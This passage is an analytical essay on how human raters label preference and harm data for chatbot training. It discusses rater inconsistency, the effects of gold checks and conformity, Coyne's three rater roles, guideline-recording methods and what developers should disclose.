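Differences between raters also persist when everyone follows the same procedure. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. The experts were more alike when they chose between two options, which suggests that part of the difference came from how they used the scale. Even then, one expert never declared a tie, while another declared one for 25.7% of pairs. Aesthetic taste probably varies more than readings of a safety rule, but personal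 habits can also persist when raters apply a safety rule under a common procedure.

A single dataset can contain some labels that record the developer's standard and others that record the rater's own view. Suppose the guidelines settle 80% of pairs, and raters give the guideline answer to those 97% of the time. On the other 20%, they use their own judgment and split 70 to 30. Two raters will agree on about 87% of all pairs, which looks like strong evidence of a shared standard, although a fifth of the labels record personal judgment. Outsiders could see the difference if the developer reported agreement separately for pairs the guidelines settle (94%) and pairs they don't (58%).

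### Without checks, would raters report their real preferences?

Dropping the guidelines and the checks may not show a developer what people prefer, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In 1964, Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were nearly unrelated. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. She may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

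Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an answer reflects a stable preference:

| Test | What the developer does | What inconsistent answers may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats the same item later | No settled preference |
| Framing | Rewords an item without changing its meaning | A preference built from the wording |
| Order | Swaps the order of the two responses | A habit, such as favouring the first response |
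| Related items | Asks about the same value in different cases | No coherent position |

The time and framing tests require repeated or reworded items, which most preference datasets lack.

To test whether ratings were consistent over time, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. One rater gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 47 to a chatbot that had only repeated the question. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled preference.

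The researchers chose only inconsistent cases to classify, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of greetings and other pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes. Raters also scored replies as part of whole conversations, and the same reply may deserve different scores in different conversations. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. It is 20% of similar pairs in the paper's main analysis, but about 55% in a later robustness check that counts far more pairs.

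The test of framing used a dataset with no detailed guidelines. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They gave an example for each end of the scale and told people to use their own values for everything in between. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in the data, and ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons. But the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the pairs, and more than 100 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected.

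The three pairs that asked for essentially the same thing are a better test. On those pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for the same kind of help. However, three pairs is a very small sample, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

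### How much did filtering inconsistent raters change?

The details in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix point to smaller effects than the 18.6% of flipped verdicts and the shift of over 13 points mentioned earlier. For this analysis, they grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / expected variance for random prompts

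where the random prompts come from her own ratings. A score near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts.

Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those above it. If the two groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

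To measure how often verdicts changed, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. A developer that kept only the more consistent raters would therefore still change a substantial share of verdicts, about one in nine.

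It is also doubtful that the filter removes people without real preferences. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives an innocent privacy question 5 and a dangerous one 90 varies a lot within the theme because she is paying attention to the difference. Someone who gives every privacy question 80 looks more consistent and also stricter. That could explain part of the gap in average ratings, and the filter may therefore remove some careful raters.

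### Unstable answers can still contain preferences

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a more direct measure of stability. Participants compared two chatbot responses and said which they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The team nonetheless tested models only on the "much better" answers, which left out people's milder preferences.

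A repeat rate of 68% can come from preferences that are real but weak. Someone who chooses her favourite of two responses 80% of the time would repeat her answer 68% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for Tom's 20% error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such weak preferences can be useful for training, but they object to treating them the same as answers with no preference behind them or answers that depend on irrelevant wording.

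There is also some evidence that unguided ratings are more than noise. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and that more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Random answers would not be correlated with such traits. But the traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, so they are weak predictors of any one person's view.

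Inattention could also produce many of the same inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. That makes general carelessness less likely, but a rater who passes a check can still skim the next item.

A developer that abandoned quality control would collect a mixture of settled views, passing reactions and careless clicks, and could not tell them apart from a single label per item. It would need a different kind of check to do so. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a project with a $5,000 labelling budget.

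The effect of conformity also depends on what it replaces. When Ana, who consistently objects to general information about crime, gives the guideline answer, the dataset loses a settled view. Less is lost when the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 conforms, because she had little of a settled view. She may also be easier to train than Ana. If so, a large rise in agreement after training would partly reflect raters who had no firm opinion to begin with.

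### An experiment that would separate the checks

To find out what the checks themselves do, a developer could extend the pay experiment outlined earlier to the other checks. It would hold the guidelines fixed and randomly assign raters to five groups:

- Guidelines only: raters study the guidelines and start work.
- Silent checks: raters know that hidden gold items can end their work, but never see the answers.
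- Corrective feedback: raters see the correct answer and an explanation after each gold item.
- Agreement pay: raters earn a bonus when their answer matches another rater's.
- Calibration: raters discuss sample items with a trainer before starting.

Every group would do the same number of practice items, because practice alone can change ratings. Groups without the agreement bonus would receive a flat payment about equal to the average bonus, so that higher pay could not explain the results.

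Besides giving her ordinary label, each rater would say which response she personally prefers and which one she thinks the guidelines favour. The developer should ask these questions in separate sessions and vary which comes first, because a rater who answered them all at once might adjust one answer to match another. Researchers outside the vendor should collect the personal answers, both before the checks begin and after they end, and keep them from anyone who decides about pay or removal.

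Take an item for which the guidelines favour B and a rater who preferred A at the start. Her later answers would help to show what had happened:

| Response she thinks the guidelines favour | Her ordinary label | Her personal preference at the end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | A | She applies the standard but still disagrees with it |
| B | B | B | She has come to share the standard, or says she has |
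| B | A | A | She understands the standard and rejects it |
| A | A | A | She has misread the guidelines |
| A | B | A | She has learned which answer the checks reward, but not the rule |

The items should include factual questions, cases that the guidelines leave open, and cases in which the guidelines clearly favour one response but most people prefer the other. To find the last kind, the developer would have to test items on people it had not selected for agreement. The developer should also repeat some personal questions a week later, since a change of mind means little if the rater had no stable preference.

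Raters who fail the silent checks need to stay in the study. The vendor could end their ordinary work, as its rules require, but still pay them to answer the final questions. If they left, the developer could mistake the effect of removing them for a change in how individual raters answer.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in guideline answers from 50% to 60% on contested items, the experiment would need about 385 independent answers per group. But one rater's answers tend to resemble each other. With 20 contested items per rater and a correlation of 0.2 between a rater's answers, the experiment would need about 93 raters per group, or 465 in total. At three hours each and $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $28,000. The calibration group would have to be larger, because raters who train together influence one another.

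The contested items would be the most informative. If corrective feedback taught raters the rule and moved their ordinary labels to B, but their private preferences stayed at A, the labels would record the developer's standard and the private answers would record the raters' own view, which that standard had displaced. If paying raters for agreement instead moved the labels toward A, even though every rater could read guidelines that called for B, the data would mostly record how raters expect each other to label.

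## When should raters be held to the developer's standard?

Even a perfect experiment could only show whose standard the labels reflect. Whether that standard is right depends on what the developer hired its raters to do. In a June 2026 paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Coyne distinguishes three jobs a rater might have.

### Three jobs with different rules

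A rater may apply the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time to decide. She does this well if she gives the answer the staff would have given. If they disagree with her, they can overrule her, because they did not ask for her own opinion.

A rater may instead supply evidence. A pharmacist can tell the developer whether a dose is correct, and a sample of users can tell it whether people find a joke offensive. The staff have a reason to reconsider when such raters disagree with them.

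Raters may also have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. In his view, they have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. One objection is that the developer still writes the questions and pays the raters. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then let them decide.

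Each job calls for a different pipeline:

| Job | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who answer as its staff would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels from staff; agreement between raters | Majority answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters; gold labels from an independent source | Usually the majority answer |
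| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Attention and self-consistency | Share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the chatbot be able to say this?" | Attention and self-consistency | A voting rule the developer can defend as fair |

Coyne advises against gold labels and agreement scores for the last two jobs, since people who represent a divided public ought to disagree. He doesn't suggest another way to catch careless raters, so the checks in those two rows are additions to his account, as is independent gold for facts. One simple check comes from *AUV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of interface designs for which 51 professional designers scored screens from 1 to 5. The team removed seven who had given every item the same extreme score. This check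 requires no gold label and favours no opinion about design, but it would miss a designer who alternated between 4 and 5 without looking at the screens.

Gold labels written by the developer's staff are suitable only for testing raters who are meant to apply the staff's judgment to more cases. Suppose 60% of a community finds a certain kind of phrase offensive, but the staff who write the gold labels for an entrance test don't. People who object to such phrases pass 20% of the time, and everyone else passes 90% of the time. Of every 100 applicants from the community, 12 who object and 36 who don't will pass. If the developer then asks these 48 people about the phrase, only 25% will object, which badly underestimates the share of the community that does. If the raters were going to vote on the chatbot's behaviour, the developer's test would have determined who could vote.

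### One song lyric, several answers

A user asks a chatbot to explain a song, and the response quotes a line containing an ethnic slur. A representative sample of 100 raters from the population judges whether the response is offensive. Ten of them belong to the group the slur targets, and nine of those say yes. Thirty-one of the other 90 also say yes, for a total of 40.

If the raters' job is to apply the developer's judgment, the correct rating depends on the guidelines. Suppose the guidelines allow a chatbot to quote a slur when it discusses a song. Then the 40 raters who objected to the quote made a mistake, and the developer should retrain them or clarify the rule.

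If the raters supply evidence about community views, none of them has made a mistake. The developer learns that 40% of people find the response offensive, including perhaps 90% of the targeted group. It should recruit more people from that group, because ten are too few for a reliable figure. Coyne thinks questions of offensiveness usually call for this kind of evidence. But the developer's staff can't decide from the percentages alone whether the chatbot should quote the line. They also have to decide how much offence is too much.

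The developer might instead want to know whether the quotation does harm, regardless of what most people think. In that case Coyne favours a diverse group over a proportional one, because people in different positions may notice different harms.

If the raters have authority, their vote decides. A simple majority lets the chatbot quote the line, while a rule that gives the targeted group a veto would forbid it. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win another. That prospect does little for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and loses every vote about slurs.

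### Why a developer may want conformity

Users need a product to behave consistently, so two people who ask nearly the same question about burglary should get the same kind of answer. If the developer collects one label per pair of responses, and raters using their own judgment split 70 to 30, two near-identical pairs will get opposite labels 42% of the time. If raters instead follow a rule 97% of the time, that falls to about 6%. A reward model averages over many labels, so the chatbot won't be as erratic as the data, but it will learn a compromise between the raters' views that nobody chose.

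Written rules are also easier to criticise than private taste. Once Surge's guidance became public, anyone could object to a particular line, such as the one about jokes. If 40 freelancers had each followed their own sense of humour, critics would have had no written rule to object to. This argument only works if the developer publishes its rules, which Surge hadn't meant to do.

When raters follow the developer's guidelines, responsibility stays with the developer. If raters correctly apply a rule and the chatbot then gives harmful advice, the company that wrote the rule can't blame the raters. Coyne sees this as a reason to have raters extend the developer's judgment, because otherwise it may be unclear who is responsible. He also thinks companies have some right to decide how their own products talk, especially in matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

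Letting raters follow their own values isn't necessarily more democratic than holding them to the developer's standard. A vendor's raters are whoever wanted the work and passed the tests. If they follow their own values, the chatbot reflects the values of a few dozen unelected people, whom the public can't hold to account as it can a company.

### Recording the rule behind each label

A developer that wants raters to follow its guidelines should be able to show which rule produced each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Raters see the guidelines but not the possible labels. They record which guidelines apply to each item, and the researchers use a fixed key to convert those records into labels.

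For the pair about breaking into office buildings, a rater might record "general information about crime is allowed", and the key would convert this into a choice of the general answer. If the developer later reversed that rule, it could find every label that depended on the rule and change the key without paying for new ratings.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method with four people and 200 sentences from news articles. One pair labelled each sentence subjective or objective in the usual way, while the other pair chose which of 12 guidelines applied to it. Agreement on the final labels was similar within each pair, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.62 on two batches for the usual method and 0.46 and 0.58 for the new one. The second pair agreed less on which guidelines applied, with alphas of 0.29 and 0.39.

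The second pair recorded different guidelines for 115 sentences, but the key produced the same label for 66 of them. If the 115 are out of all 200 sentences, the pair agreed on the label for 151 and had recorded different guidelines for 44% of those. An ordinary agreement score would count all 151 as agreement. Some of the differences may be harmless, since two guidelines can apply to the same sentence. But if a developer changed one of the two guidelines, some labels that had matched would then differ.

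The pair using the usual method said they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed the guidelines by then, but there is no way to tell from their labels.

Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for labels alone. At $15 an hour, that raises the cost from $15 to $37.50. Hiding the labels also doesn't ensure adherence to the guidelines by definition, although Ruggeri and colleagues say it does. A rater can decide that a sentence is subjective, guess which guidelines lead to that label, and pick one of them. This would be even easier when comparing two chatbot responses, because the rater knows which one she wants to win.

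If raters could record "no rule applies" when the guidelines don't settle a case, the developer would know which labels came from personal judgment. It could then send those items to a representative sample of people or write a new rule.

### Whose preference is it?

Holding raters to the developer's standard is hardest to defend when the developer presents their labels as human preference. *The Consensus Trap* argues that workers in insecure jobs comply with requesters instead of giving their honest view, because disagreement could cost them money. Their labels then seem to independently support a standard that the requester set. In *Platform Authority and Data Quality*, Posada (2023) describes platforms that rely on exploited workers, especially in Africa and Latin America, while asserting what counts as ground truth. He calls this "epistemic authoritarianism". These criticisms show who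 has power over raters, but they don't establish how many labels that power changes.

Enforcing conformity can also remove knowledge from the data that the developer lacks. *The Consensus Trap* cites research in which people were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and other work in which men overlooked street safety risks that women experienced. *label from Somewhere* (2026) similarly objects to pipelines that treat raters as interchangeable and so hide how their social position affects their labels. If nobody on the developer's staff recognises a slur, the gold label will be wrong, and a rater who does recognise it will fail the item.

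Coyne uses "misattribution" for public descriptions of raters' work that contradict themselves or don't match the pipeline. For example, a company might keep only raters who agree with its staff, then say it deferred to representatives of the public. If the chatbot later causes harm, those representatives seem partly responsible, even though the company followed its own judgment. Coyne likens this to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. He doesn't name a developer that has done it. InstructGPT is a poor example, because its team openly said the model followed the researchers' preferences.

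Coyne also argues that raters chosen for their agreement with designers can't claim to represent the public, since their authority depends on their independence. The example in which objectors fell from 60% to 25% supports him, but the damage depends on what the test covers. Screening with gold items that people of every outlook answer the same way would mostly preserve the range of opinion. A language test might exclude some groups, but it wouldn't directly select for the designers' values. Meta's test for Llama 2 would directly select for those values, because it compared candidates' preferences with those of its own team.

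A developer can have both representation and conformity if one group writes the guidelines and another applies them. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chose the principles and a language model applied them. Coyne describes the model as extending that group's judgment. Paid raters could likewise apply guidelines that a representative group had written. Strict gold labels would then help protect the public's decision from raters who disliked it, provided the group or someone it trusted had approved the labels.

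### Do real projects fit the three jobs?

Coyne sorts several well-known projects by the job their raters did, and some don't fit his categories well. He classifies InstructGPT's raters as extending the designers' judgment, which matches how OpenAI screened them. But he quotes only half of the team's statement, and the other half refers to the raters' preferences.

He criticises OpenAI for asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, because this seems to treat the candidates as a source of evidence. But he also accepts that designers may want a chatbot to follow a community's standards, and says they should then choose raters who know that community. OpenAI may simply have wanted its chatbot to avoid offending various groups, which would justify the question under his own framework.

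Coyne places the raters for Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot from Google's DeepMind, in the evidence category. They judged whether a response broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", which looks like a factual question. They were also extending DeepMind's judgment, because they were applying rules it had chosen to new cases.

In jury learning, Coyne's example of authority, the developer chooses the mix of jurors and a model predicts their votes, so the people who are supposed to have authority never see the item. The method also doesn't require the jury to be representative, although he makes this a condition of authority. The three jobs seem to describe individual decisions within a project better than whole projects.

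Coyne is probably right that many raters don't know whether their job is to apply company policy or give their own views. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that instructions often underspecify how to judge responses, especially when the raters are experts, because researchers don't think it is their place to tell them. Coyne warns that some raters will then do one job and some the other. He calls this "fragmentation" and suggests it may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low.

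The experiment by Röttger and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Raters told to report their personal feelings knew exactly what their job was, yet they agreed with each other barely more often than raters given only a short definition of hate speech. At least on those posts, most of the disagreement seems to have come from real differences of opinion or carelessness rather than confusion about the job.

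### Separate pipelines for separate qualities

Coyne mainly recommends splitting a rating into separate qualities and building a suitable pipeline for each. Experts would judge factual accuracy, a representative sample would judge offensiveness, and raters who know the developer's taste would judge tone. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, which suggests that splitting can work, although that project didn't assign a different kind of rater to each quality.

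Splitting a judgment into separate criteria also makes the work longer. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 participants compared pairs of images. Rating all six criteria at once tired them, so the team showed three at random. Halving the criteria per comparison doubles the number of comparisons needed to collect the same number of ratings on each criterion.

No critical reply to Coyne's paper seems to have appeared yet, but one project has put his idea of authority into practice. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a designated lead from each of three disability communities, two in Kenya and one in the United States, rated AI-generated images of that community. Because the leads couldn't consistently separate poor representation from poor image quality, the team asked for one overall score from 1 to 5, the opposite of what Coyne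 recommends.

Coyne requires a random or representative group, but in this project one lead spoke for each community. The leads' authority came from working with other members to agree on how the community wanted to appear, and from collecting photographs that showed it. This may give them a better claim to speak for the community than random selection would, but relying on one lead makes the data depend heavily on that person's consistency. When one lead rated images a second time, the weighted kappa between the two sets of scores, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.54.

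The researchers trained a model on each lead's scores and tested it on new images that the same lead had rated. The correlation between the model's rankings and the lead's ranged from 0.22 to 0.50, compared with roughly zero for an untrained version, so the model had learned something about the lead's judgment. To find out whether the lead's scores represented the community, the researchers would have to ask other members to rate the same images. They also removed images with deformed bodies before the leads saw them, to spare them distress, which meant that the researchers made some decisions themselves.

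### Who assigns the jobs and combines the scores?

A developer with separate scores still has to combine them. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for inoffensiveness, while response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weighted average, A wins only if accuracy gets more than 62.5% of the weight. Even if a representative panel scored inoffensiveness, whoever sets the weights can make the panel's view irrelevant.

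Coyne acknowledges this problem but points out that a single pipeline also weighs one quality against another, just less visibly. He proposes asking which of the three jobs should settle each conflict. This doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to answer that question, and at present it is normally the developer. Separate pipelines would at least turn the weighting into a number the developer could publish.

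How to settle each question is also contentious. Coyne would let the nature of the question decide. He would use evidence for questions about facts and community standards, and leave questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree to either the developer or a representative group. But some questions are of more than one kind. Coyne accepts that there is a fact of the matter about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but he would have the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won, because a refusal to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could then vote that the chatbot should not give the documented result, which someone who sees this as a question of accuracy would call a failure, but someone who sees it as a public decision might accept.

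If the raters' job is ambiguous, a developer could define it in whichever way gives the answer it wants. The developer should therefore state the job before collecting any ratings, and publish enough about its quality control for outsiders to check the claim.

### What outsiders would need to know

| What the developer discloses | What it helps outsiders find out |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the gold labels, and from what source | Whether raters had to match staff, independent facts or a community's decision |
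| Pass marks, and the subjects the test items covered | Whether someone who rejected a contested rule could pass |
| How many raters it removed, why, and on which items they had failed | Whether removal targeted carelessness or a particular view |
| The labels it discarded, or at least how they were distributed | Whether a minority answer disappeared after collection |
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates | Which rules raters were following when they gave each label |
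| The exact question, and how it combined labels and scores | Whether it asked for a policy judgment, a belief or a vote, and how much the answer counted |

A developer's claim that its raters represented the public is hard to believe if its staff wrote gold labels on contested questions, the pass mark was 80%, and a third of the raters failed. The claim is more plausible if the gold items were all factual, few raters failed, and the developer kept every label. Dated guidelines allow a further test. If most raters switch answers in the week a rule changes, they are probably applying the rule rather than reporting their own views.

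The academic papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed released guidelines for only 34.1% of labelling tasks and reported on training for 18.7%. In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their labelling. Reporting had been improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards. This suggests that asking authors to reflect on these details may not be enough, though it doesn't show that the checklist failed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also call for similar reporting when language models do the labelling, including the exact model, its version and its prompts. The same should apply when a model writes the gold labels that people have to match.

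Developers have a good reason not to publish gold items that are still in use, because raters could memorise them. They could publish the items after retiring them, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest.
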